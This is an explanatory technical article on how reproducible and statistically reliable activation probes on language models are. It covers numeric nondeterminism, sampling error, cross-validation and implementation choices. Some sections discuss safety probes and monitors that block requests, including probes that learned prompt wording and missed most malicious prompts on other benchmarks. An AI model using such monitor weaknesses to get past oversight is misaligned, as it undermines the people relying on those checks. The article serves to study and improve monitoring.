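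Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to write about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

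Rounding is more likely to change a token in a longer response. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 points on AIME'24 competition problems in bfloat16, and zero in float32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in float32, though over 90% of the bfloat16 responses diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in float32.

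### One probe on several extractions

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (preprint, September 2026) tests whether such differences affect probes. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in each of the three formats. It extracted activations at four depths and four token positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th greedily generated tokens. PyTorch's deterministic mode was on throughout.

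Each probe predicted either whether a sentence from a film review was positive or whether a text message was spam. For each combination of model, data set, format, depth and position, the study trained a logistic regression and two networks with hidden layers, all on activations from batches of 4, which produced 864 probes. Gemma's activations exceeded float16's maximum of 65,504 and became unusable, which left 768 probes. The study then scored each probe on test activations from every other usable configuration of its model, a total of 5,568 transfers.

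At the last prompt token, accuracy was unchanged in 74% of the 1,392 transfers. The largest change was 0.47 points, a net difference of five of the 1,066 film-review test sentences. Gains and losses were about equally common.

To count flipped verdicts, the study ran the same probe on two extractions of the same test texts and compared the predictions one by one. It also recorded whether the two runs had generated the same tokens at all the positions it logged:

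| Token that the probe reads | Verdicts flipped, all texts | Verdicts flipped, same tokens | Verdicts flipped, diverged tokens | Mean accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

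At the prompt, where both runs read the same text, 0.076% of verdicts flipped. At the 20th generated token, about a fifth of the comparisons were between texts that had diverged, and these accounted for about 96% of the flips.

When continuations diverge, the probe's verdicts more likely flip because the text has changed than because these texts are harder to classify. Before the model had generated anything, verdicts on the same texts flipped in only 0.11% of cases (first row of the table), and the flip rate rises after the tokens differ. Part of the increase from the 5th to the 20th token occurs because only a third of the diverging texts had diverged by the 5th token.

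The number format mostly determines how often the text changes. The second column below gives the median distance between two activation vectors as a percentage of the vector's length, shown as a range across models.

| Difference between the two runs | Change in prompt activations | Texts with a different 20th token | Verdicts flipped at the prompt | Verdicts flipped at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
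| Batch size, in float32 | 0–0.00005% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.13–0.17% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.49–1.3% | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| float32 and float16 | 0.11–0.16% | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| float32 and bfloat16 | 0.44–1.0% | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |

For Llama and Qwen, changing the batch size changed bfloat16 activations about eight times as much as float16 activations. This ratio is expected because float16 has three more fraction bits, which makes its rounding error 2³ = 8 times smaller. For Gemma, changing only the batch size in bfloat16 changed the activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did (0.49% against 0.44%). The changes had no consistent direction. Activations from batches of 4 and 16 were no further apart than those from batches of 4 and 8, so each batch size behaves like a new random draw of rounding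 error.

In bfloat16, using a different batch size changed the model's first generated token for 2.1% of texts but flipped only 0.14% of the probe's classifications, although both depend on the same forward pass. The token changes more often because the model picks it from more than 100,000 options and the top two are often close, whereas the probe compares one number with a threshold and most texts score far from it.

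In float32, changing only the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. These verdicts aren't independent, because they come from 1,870 test texts, each counted 108 times for different models, batch sizes, probes and positions. For Llama and Qwen, nearly all the prompt activations were identical to the last bit, which makes a flip there almost impossible. This is strong evidence that float32 verdicts don't depend on batch size for the hardware and batch sizes tested, but kernels on another processor could behave differently.

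### Why accuracy misses most of the flips

If c verdicts become correct and w become wrong among n examples, the flip rate is (c + w)/n, but accuracy changes by only (c − w)/n. Because these changes partly cancelled, the change in accuracy was about half the flip rate at the prompt and about a ninth of it at the 20th token. The flips at the 20th token were also split almost evenly between the classes, with 6,671 verdicts moving from the first class to the second and 6,813 moving the other way.

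These factors depend on the number of flips. If each of F flips is equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, the expected size of the net change is about √(2F/π) examples. The two test sets have 935 examples on average, so a flip rate of 2.76% means 26 flips and an expected net change of about four examples, or 0.4 points. The number of flips grows in proportion to the size of the test set, but the expected net change grows only with its square root, so accuracy would understate the flips by more on a larger test set.

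The AUROC changed by at most 0.05 points, so a researcher who compares two probes by AUROC can ignore the flips. But if a monitor uses the probe to block individual requests, two people could send the same message and get different decisions.

### Larger batches and harder data

Production systems often use batches much larger than 16, and larger batches may use different kernels. The two tasks are fairly easy: accuracy at the prompt averages about 85% to 87% for film reviews and 98% to 99% for spam. A safety probe on harder data would have more examples near its threshold, and probably more flips. The study measured flips only for probes trained on final-layer activations in float32 and didn't test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

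The two 8-billion-parameter models didn't fit on the study's usual processor in float32, so their float32 runs used a different one. For these models, a difference between float32 and a shorter format could also come from the change of processor. The comparisons between batch sizes don't have this problem, and the comparisons made on a single processor support the same conclusions.

Khatri and Chan's 2026 reproduction of safety probes, cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, also found that batch size left prompt activations largely unchanged. More detailed evidence on harmful requests is about the refusals models generate rather than their activations. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared the same prompts under different batch conditions at fixed decoding settings. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters,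 safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had labelled differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it depends on one reviewer's judgement.

Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and models whose outputs changed more often in general also had more changed safety labels (correlation 0.91). Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had appeared to flip, using vLLM, another program for serving models. Of these, 22 flipped again with the standard kernels and none did with batch-invariant kernels. This supports the same explanation, that batch size affects rounding, which in turn changes the text.

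Continuous batching, in which requests join and leave a batch as they arrive, is closer to production. Kadadekar found no overall effect of the other requests in the batch under this setup, but the test could only detect differences of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. The test would have missed an effect of the size found for probes. None of these experiments measures a probe's flip rate under production traffic.

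### Sampled text

Many applications generate text at a temperature T above zero, choosing token i next with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the model's score for that token. A probe applied to the response therefore gets a new input with each sample.

Rounding changes the text only where two tokens nearly tie, but sampling can change it wherever a second token has an appreciable probability. Suppose each step is a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two samples pick the same token with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and agree on all of the first 20 tokens with probability 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, about three quarters of the texts in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* agreed at every logged position up to the 20th token after the batch size changed.

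We lack direct measurements of how much a probe's verdicts vary between sampled responses, but the greedy results allow a rough guess. If nearly all pairs of samples diverge, and verdicts on diverged text flip as often as they did in the greedy results, about 13% of verdicts would differ between two samples. That is almost five times the overall rate at the 20th token. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since it depends on the task, the temperature and how many tokens the probe reads.

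Some of these changes in the probe's verdict would be correct. If a probe detects deception in the response, one sample may be deceptive and the next honest, so a researcher who draws new responses also has to label them again. But a film review has the same sentiment whatever the model writes next, so two different verdicts on it can't both be right.

Fixing the sampling seed doesn't guarantee the same text if the configuration changes. Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each AIME'24 problem at a temperature of 0.7 under six configurations. In bfloat16, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across the configurations. Another model's standard deviation in float32 was exactly zero, which would be very unlikely unless all the configurations used the same random draws. A new seed could have caused about as much variation as the 1.72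 points, since fresh draws for 480 answers would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/480), or 2.3 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to rounding, but that may not be the only cause, because the 7B model's standard deviation was still 1.18 points in float32. They also mention that a different order of computation can change the sequence of random numbers.

### Stored activations

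Running a large language model takes far more compute than training a small probe, so researchers often extract the activations once, store them and train all their probes on the stored copy. This practice, called caching, holds every source of variation in this section fixed, because the batch size, number format, processor, software version and any sampled text keep the values they had during extraction.

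Let s be the probe's score and A the stored activations. With the examples and the code fixed, the law of total variance splits the variance of s into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | A)] + Var(E[s | A])

The first part is the variance between training runs on the same stored activations, averaged over possible extractions. The second is the variance across extractions of the score averaged over training runs. Retraining on one set of stored activations estimates only Var(s | A) for that set, and estimating the second part requires at least two extractions. The rerun of probe training in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* used stored activations, so it couldn't have detected the flips that the study found by comparing extractions.

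Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran all their experiments on one GPU with an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, seed 42, greedy decoding and fixed splits. They chose these settings so that a rerun would give the same results, but such a rerun can't show the effect of a different batch size or number format. Their detection probes read existing texts from the data sets, so rounding can't change the words. For fixed texts, the results from *Same Probe, Different Numbers* suggest that effect is small, although that study didn't test 8-bit models.

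Caching can also make test conditions more uniform than deployment conditions. If the training and test activations come from the same extraction, the probe is tested only with the batch size and format it was trained on, whereas in deployment the batch depends on how the server groups requests.

A researcher who also stores the generated text can separate rounding from changes in wording. Passing the stored text through the model again as a prompt gives new activations for exactly the same words. If the researcher changes only the batch size for this second pass, any flipped verdict comes from rounding in the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* recommends re-encoding the text this way, under deterministic settings, for monitors that read generated text. It also suggests generating the text with batch-invariant kernels or measuring the monitor's own flip rate.

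## How much does the score depend on which examples were used?

Retraining a probe or repeating the extraction leaves the texts as they were. With other texts, the score could change for two reasons: other training examples would produce a different probe, and other test examples would give the same probe a different score. Let p(T) be the accuracy that a probe trained on the set T would reach on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. If the test set is a random sample of n examples, independent of T, the law of total variance gives

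Var(score) = Var[p(T)] + E[p(T)(1 − p(T))]/n

The term Var[p(T)] comes from the choice of training examples, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it. The other term, the item sampling error, shrinks as n grows. Both apply even to a probe without a seed, such as regularised logistic regression, because its solution depends on the training set.

### Item sampling error in an accuracy

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation it would have over repeated samples. For a fixed probe with true accuracy p and n independent test examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

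SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The film-review test set in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* has 1,066 examples. An accuracy of 85% on a set that size has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/1,066) = 0.0109, or 1.1 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 2.1 points, to either side, from 82.9% to 87.1%. Halving its width takes four times as many examples.

The standard error formula fails when the score is near 100%. A probe that gets 100 of 100 examples right has an estimated standard error of zero, although its true accuracy could be 97%. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy compatible with the observed score, which in this case is 96.3% to 100%.

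When two probes are tested on the same examples, their scores share most of their sampling error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score. McNemar's test uses only the examples on which exactly one of the two is right. Suppose that probe A alone is right on 25 of the 1,066 examples and probe B alone on 15, which puts A ahead by 0.94 points. If the probes were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a result at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.15. The difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 if the two scores are treated as independent.

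In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) compared item sampling error with the effect of seeds. Their benchmark tests models on questions about images and video and involves no probes, but the same statistics apply. They ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three different seeds. They also calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling the test items 10,000 times.

| Task | Test items | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | 95% interval from item sampling (points) |
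|---|---|---|---|
| Event verification | 163 | 0.31 | ±7.64 |
| Video question answering | 1,195 | 0.09 | ±2.68 |
| Spatial pointing | 1,005 | 0.42 | ±2.94 |
| Video captioning | 104 | 0.32 | ±2.26 |
| Object tracking | 200 | 0.40 | ±2.90 |

Dividing the half-widths by 1.96 gives standard errors between 3.6 and 15 times the standard deviations across seeds. For video question answering, where the model scored 66.44%, the formula above also gives ±2.68. A small spread across seeds is expected, because greedy decoding leaves little for the seed to change. Bhat and colleagues warn that seed runs cannot measure uncertainty from item sampling, which they consider the dominant source, and that the seed figures should not be treated as confidence intervals. They recommend using the item intervals to compare models. Since all their models answered the same items, bootstrapping the difference between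 two models' scores would usually be more precise.

### AUROC and detection rates at few false alarms

For AUROC, the usual formula is one that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. With n₁ harmful examples, n₀ harmless ones and an AUROC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful examples both score higher than one random harmless example, and Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful example scores higher than two random harmless ones. If only A is known, the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) are often good enough. They are exact when the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions.

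With A = 0.92 and 500 examples of each class, the standard error is 0.009. With 50 harmful and 950 harmless examples, it is 0.027, three times as large, even though both test sets have 1,000 examples. The size of the smaller class therefore matters more than the size of the test set.

A monitor for rare attacks has to keep false alarms low, so its developers may prefer to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. This detection rate is much more sensitive than AUROC to which examples were used. With 500 harmless test examples, a 1% false positive rate allows five false alarms, so the threshold goes just below the fifth-highest harmless score. The exact scores of the other 495 don't affect the threshold, as long as they are lower.

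The true false positive rate at this threshold on new harmless examples follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 496. Its mean is 1.0%, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.3% to 2.0%. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and the probe detects half the attacks at a false positive rate of 1% (an AUROC of 0.95), then across that range the threshold set on 500 examples would detect from 35% to 61% of attacks. Adding harmful test examples would measure the detection rate at that threshold more precisely, but would not change the threshold. One mislabelled prompt among the five could shift it.

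### The effect of the training examples

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a data set built around common misconceptions. In one experiment, they varied the number of labelled training examples. Their logistic-regression probe for Qwen2-7B used eight numbers calculated from each activation vector, and they repeated the training with five seeds:

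| Training labels | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.636 | 0.042 |
| 25 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.825 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.014 |
| 400 | 0.894 | 0.010 |

With few labels, the choice of training examples can affect the score more than most differences between methods. For GPT-2, the score of a probe trained on five labels had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for 200 labels. Part of each spread may come from how the examples were split for testing.

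An evaluation can isolate the effect of the training examples by training probes on several training samples and scoring them all on one fixed test set, as Chen and colleagues did for their diffusion-model probes. The choice of test examples then shifts every probe's score by nearly the same amount. Item sampling error, the variation due to the choice of test examples, is easier to isolate because a bootstrap over the test examples needs only one trained probe.

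### Fixed and random splits

Many data sets come with a standard split. Some researchers instead assign each text by its hash, a random-looking number that a program calculates from the text and that is always the same for the same text. For instance, texts whose hash ends in 0 or 1 might go into the test set. Exact duplicates then always go into the same set, and adding new texts doesn't move old ones.

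Both methods give every run the same training and test examples, so comparing runs can't show how the choice of either set affects the score. The formulas above can still estimate item sampling error from one run, but one run can't show how a different training set would have changed the probe. Adding the same new string to every text before hashing gives a new split.

In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested whether published rankings depend on the split. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers that had each claimed the best result on a standard split of *Wall Street Journal* text, and got six to run. On the standard split, the published ranking held, and every pairwise difference between taggers was significant by McNemar's test. They then retrained and retested the six on 20 random splits.

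Most neighbouring taggers in the ranking kept their order. But the Stanford tagger, which had beaten LAPOS by 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split, was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits and was worse on two. On a version of the text with new annotations, it was worse on 14. Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the apparent improvement was overfitted to the standard split. They corrected the significance threshold for 20 tests, which made it harder to reach on the random splits than on the standard one. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast between them, but the reversals don't depend on the threshold.

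They recommended random splits for comparing systems. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits are too optimistic as well. They compared standard and random splits with new samples from similar sources, such as another newspaper or a later year. Random splits gave better results than new samples on all seven tasks.

Two of the tasks used logistic-regression probes on BERT, an early language model. In one, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. The training sentences came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new samples from Project Gutenberg books. Søgaard and colleagues report the error reduction (s − b)/(1 − b), where s is the probe's score and b is the score of random guessing. The error reduction was 0.800 on the standard split, 0.808 on random splits and 0.450 on the new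 samples. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy fell from about 90% to 72.5%.

Two other splits were deliberately unfair. Putting the longest sentences in the test set gave an error reduction of 0.695, and choosing test sentences as different as possible from the training sentences gave 0.706. Even these results were far above the one on new samples. But on the other probing task, predicting which word a sentence contains, both unfair splits were slightly harder than the new samples.

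Rankings changed too. Removing one layer from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its accuracy on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new sample from 0.927 to 0.930. Søgaard and colleagues therefore prefer several independent test sets, or biased splits when such test sets are unavailable.

The two papers partly answer different questions. Random splits estimate how a method would do on more text from the same collection, which is a reasonable target for deciding whether a 0.13-point lead is luck. Søgaard and colleagues want to know how it would do on text that users might reasonably expect it to handle. Gutenberg books seem to be a different population from the Toronto corpus, so the fall isn't sampling error. This supports their practical point, since a random split would never have revealed the fall.

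### Why cross-validation scores are not independent

In K-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into K folds and train K probes, each on all folds but one, then test each probe on the remaining fold. Every example is used for testing once, which suits small data sets. A standard error that treats the K scores as independent can be misleading, because the scores come from overlapping data. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, and the test examples for one probe are training examples for the other four.

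Let eᵢ be 1 if the probe tested on example i gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Each eᵢ has variance σ², two errors in the same fold have covariance ω, and two errors in different folds have covariance γ. With n examples in folds of m, the average error has variance

[σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ]/n

A formula that assumes independent examples includes only the σ²/n term of the variance. With 1,000 examples, folds of 200 and an accuracy of 85%, σ² is 0.1275. A covariance γ of 0.0001, a correlation below 0.001, would add 63% to the variance because so many pairs of examples contribute.

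Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold cross-validation score is right on average for every data distribution. The covariances between errors can't be estimated without bias from the errors themselves, because the expected value of the product eᵢeⱼ is the covariance plus the square of the true mean error, and the true mean is unknown. If an unlucky data set raises all the errors together, one round of cross-validation looks just like a round for a method with a higher error rate. They also confirmed in numerical experiments that naive estimators may grossly underestimate the variance.

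An approximate correction comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who object that most significance tests for learning algorithms ignore the choice of training set. Suppose J random splits give scores with variance v, and any two scores have correlation ρ. Their mean then has variance v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), whereas the sample variance s² of the J scores is only v(1 − ρ) on average. Setting ρ to the share of examples in the test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test), gives

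Var(mean) ≈ (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

The uncorrected formula has 1/J in place of the bracket. For ten 80/20 splits, the correction raises this term from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35, which multiplies the standard error by √3.5, or about 1.9. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.59 points.

With 100 splits, the uncorrected standard error falls to 0.10 points, but the corrected one falls only to 0.51. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) describes the same limit for experiments on websites and products, noting that beyond some point, more partitions only rearrange the information in the same data. The correction is a rule of thumb because the value of ρ is assumed, not measured, but it is easy to apply. *PairedStatsCorrected* in the machine-learning toolkit Weka needs only the ratio of test to training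 examples as an extra input.

Reshuffling the folds doesn't measure how much the score depends on the choice of examples either. In *The Confidence Manifold*, each of three seeds sets the splits and the assignment of questions to folds. The standard deviation of the probes' AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the paper's results by data set give an AUROC of 0.924 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. This small deviation is misleading because all three seeds divide the same questions, and cross-validation tests every one of them. Cho and colleagues used at most 1,280 examples per data set. Even with that many, half of them correct answers, the Hanley and McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.008, about 25 times the standard deviation across seeds.

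### Related examples on both sides of a split

The formulas so far assume that the examples are independent. But many data sets contain paraphrases, several answers to one question or many sentences from one document, and a random split puts some of these related examples in the training set and others in the test set. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that this explains why their taggers did slightly better on random splits than on the standard one. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training document and once in the test set. Shuffling individual sentences would have spread those occurrences over both sets.

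Training examples closely related to a test example usually raise the score if they share its label, because the probe has already been trained on something similar. If they have the opposite label, they can push the score below chance. One such case came up in an online discussion of truth probes for LLaMA-2-13B. The experimenter used 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country and 1,500 negated statements, training on a random 80% of each set and testing on the rest. Some accuracies were below the 50% expected from guessing.

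Participants in the discussion proposed an explanation that the experimenter found sufficient. Suppose the data contain ten statements about India, five true and five false. If most of the ones in the training set are true, most of the ones left for the test set are false. A probe that has learned to associate India with "true" then does badly on the test statements about India.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a probe that has learned only the majority label for India. With eight statements in training and two in the test set, the two test statements have the same label with probability 4/9. The training majority then has the other label, and the probe gets both wrong. With probability 5/9 the test statements have different labels, and any fixed answer gets one of them right. The expected accuracy is 5/9 × 0.5, or 28%. With a hundred statements about India instead of ten,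 it would be about 42%, so larger data sets weaken the effect. The effect is most extreme when a statement is in the training set and its negation is in the test set, because a probe that has memorised "Chennai, true" from the first will be wrong about the second.

One suggested remedy was to draw the training and test sets separately, with replacement, from all the statements. This removes the forced imbalance but can put the same statement in both sets. A grouped split avoids both problems by keeping related examples in the same set. Cho and colleagues, for example, grouped by question, so answers to the same question never appeared in both the training and test sets. The city statements could be grouped by country.

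Related examples also widen the interval, even when the split is clean. If the test set consists of groups of m examples whose errors have correlation r within a group, the variance of the accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)r times its value for independent examples. With groups of five and r = 0.3, this factor is 2.2, so 1,000 examples carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole groups. For object tracking, Bhat and colleagues resampled whole tracks instead of single video frames because frames within a track are strongly correlated.

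### Scores on another data set

A confidence interval describes accuracy on the distribution the test examples came from. Sampling theory doesn't relate that accuracy to accuracy on another distribution, so adding test examples from the same source narrows the interval for that source only.

*The Confidence Manifold* also tests probes trained on TruthfulQA on four other data sets. The Llama-3.2-1B probe had an AUROC of 0.924 on TruthfulQA, but 0.679 on FEVER, 0.611 on SciQ, 0.604 on CommonsenseQA and 0.181 on HaluEval. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.008 on each of these four data sets, while the standard deviation between the four scores is 0.23. An AUROC of 0.181 means that the probe usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.992, so the activations contained the necessary information, but the TruthfulQA probe used the wrong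 direction.

For Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, Cho and colleagues report that the standard deviation across seeds rose to about 0.20 in transfers between data sets, perhaps because of a mismatch between data set and model. With that spread, two single runs of the same procedure could easily score 0.4 and 0.7. The paper's full transfer results don't include these two models, and the figure comes from only three seeds. Still, a small spread on the original data doesn't guarantee a small spread elsewhere.

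Safety probes can fail in the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven models to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on benign prompts from Alpaca and malicious ones from BeaverTails, scored 99.5% on held-out prompts but detected only 29.0% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. One probe for Gemma-3-27b scored 99.4% on held-out prompts and 0% on HarmBench.

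To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as malicious. Accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers also rephrased the sentences. Simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on the original sources, which also suggests that wording was enough to tell the two classes apart.

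Resplitting the data could not have exposed this, because the benign and malicious prompts came from different collections, each with its own style. Every random split drew on the same collections, so the same stylistic difference between benign and malicious prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. For a claim about malicious prompts in general, the relevant sample size is closer to the number of independent collections than to the number of prompts.

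## Can two implementations of the same probe disagree?

Two programmers can follow the same methods section, with the same model, prompts and split, and still get different scores. Methods sections usually leave out some settings, so each programmer uses a library's defaults or their own usual choices. These settings don't change between runs, so rerunning the program doesn't reveal their effect.

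Write the score of run r of implementation j as

s_jr = μ + δ_j + ε_jr

where μ is the average over implementations, δ_j is the shift that belongs to implementation j, and ε_jr varies from run to run. The standard deviation depends only on how far each run is from the mean of the runs, and δ_j cancels in that difference. A hundred runs of one program estimate μ + δ_j precisely but give no information about δ_j itself. A second implementation makes δ₁ − δ₂ visible. If each program runs five times with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5) = 0.19 points, so a shift of one point would stand out. The shift can be different on another data set. A stronger penalty, for example, may help with few noisy examples and hurt with many.

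Bajwa and Poesio report that rerunning their three notebooks reproduces every number in their paper except the judge scores. Python's built-in hash function can give the same text a different value in each process, so they number their cross-validation groups in sorted order to keep the folds the same across runs. A rerun could have revealed unstable folds, but not a wrong token position, which would be the same in every run.

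### Where the activations come from

Chat models are trained on conversations formatted with a chat template, which adds special markers at the start and end of each turn. With the template, the last token is usually the same marker for every prompt, while without it the last token is the end of the user's text, often a punctuation mark. Two implementations that both probe "the last token" therefore read quite different activations if only one uses the template. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports using raw text without a chat template, padded on the left to 128 tokens.

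Padding tokens extend the shorter prompts in a batch to the length of the longest. Khatri and colleagues write their extraction step as M(xᵢ)[-1], the last entry in the sequence. That entry belongs to the prompt's last token if the padding is on the left, but if the padding is on the right, it belongs to a padding token for every prompt except the longest. Padding on the right would not crash the program, and the probe might still work fairly well, because the activation at a padding token can depend on the prompt before it. The score would probably be lower, with no sign of the cause.

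Layer numbers are also ambiguous. Some programs count the input embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first block, as layer 0, while others start with the first block's output. "Layer 16" can therefore mean the output of the 16th or the 17th block. *Language Model Probe Library*, the documentation for the Python probing package lmprobe, is compatible with both readings. Its example for a 32-block Llama model numbers the layers from 0 to 31, which fits the block outputs, but it describes the layer-0 baseline as "input embeddings only". At the final layer, programmers also have to choose whether to read the activation before or after the model's last normalisation step.

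A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token it is applied to. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, accuracy on texts whose continuations matched between runs was 94.6% at the last prompt token and 87.7% at the 20th generated token. Someone reimplementing the probe who takes "the last token" to mean the end of the response, rather than the end of the prompt, could get an accuracy several points lower.

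Many probes pool several tokens, and the name of a pooling method may not fully specify the calculation. In lmprobe, "max" means scoring every token and keeping the highest score. Another program might take the maximum of each coordinate first and score the resulting vector. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 1) and intercept −4, and a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each token scores −1, so the first method classifies the prompt as harmless. The second method scores the vector (3, 3), gets 2 and classifies the prompt as harmful.

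Two implementations can also disagree because they average different quantities. For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the raw scores w·x + b, but not the same as averaging the probabilities. Raw scores of 5, −2 and −2 have a mean of 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. The three probabilities are 0.993, 0.119 and 0.119, and their mean is 0.41, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5.

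Interpretability libraries can also rewrite a model's weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. A normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γⱼ, and a library can move these factors into the next layer's weights without changing the model's output, apart from rounding. A probe on the normalised activations then receives xⱼ instead of γⱼxⱼ. An unpenalised linear probe could compensate by rescaling its weights, but a penalised probe generally makes different predictions because the rescaled weights have a different penalty.

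A single program can prevent some of these errors. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model's answers to maths problems are correct. The probe's activations come from a second pass over the prompt in which the model judged its own answer. The extractor checks that the model checkpoint, tokenizer, prompt and opening of the reply match those of the first pass, and stops if they don't. A mismatch could shift the token position and pair an answer with the wrong activation. The check compares two stages of the same pipeline, so it doesn't test whether another team would read activations from the same token.

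### Three conventions for one penalty

Regularisation has several conventions that use similar names for different quantities. For an L2 penalty, the documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* for version 1.10 gives the objective as

(1/n) Σᵢ lossᵢ + (α/2n)‖w‖²

The parameter α replaces the older C, with α = 1/C. Multiplying the objective by nC doesn't move its minimum and gives the older form, C Σᵢ lossᵢ + ½‖w‖². Other code often minimises the mean loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², the form used earlier for the standard linear probe. The two agree if

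λ = α/n = 1/(Cn)

With the default C = 1 and n = 1,000 training examples, the equivalent λ is 0.001. A programmer who copies "1" into code that expects λ makes the penalty 1,000 times stronger. The new name, α, doesn't prevent this mistake, because α = 1 also corresponds to λ = 0.001. If C stays at 1 while the training set grows from 100 to 100,000 examples, λ falls from 0.01 to 0.00001.

A probe with one feature shows what the mistake can do. Let x be +1 for 500 harmful prompts and −1 for 500 harmless ones. The intercept is zero by symmetry, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

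w(1 + eʷ) = 1/λ

With λ = 0.001, the solution is w = 5.245 and the probe gives each harmful prompt a probability of 0.995. With λ = 1, the solution is w = 0.401 and the probability is 0.60. Both probes are 100% accurate at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 the first detects every harmful prompt and the second detects none.

With many features, the penalty can also change how the probe ranks the examples. As λ grows, the weight vector of a logistic regression on balanced classes approaches a multiple of the difference between the class means, which makes it a difference-of-means probe. The λ needed for this depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is ten times as large, weights a tenth as large make the same predictions, and their penalty is a hundredth as large.

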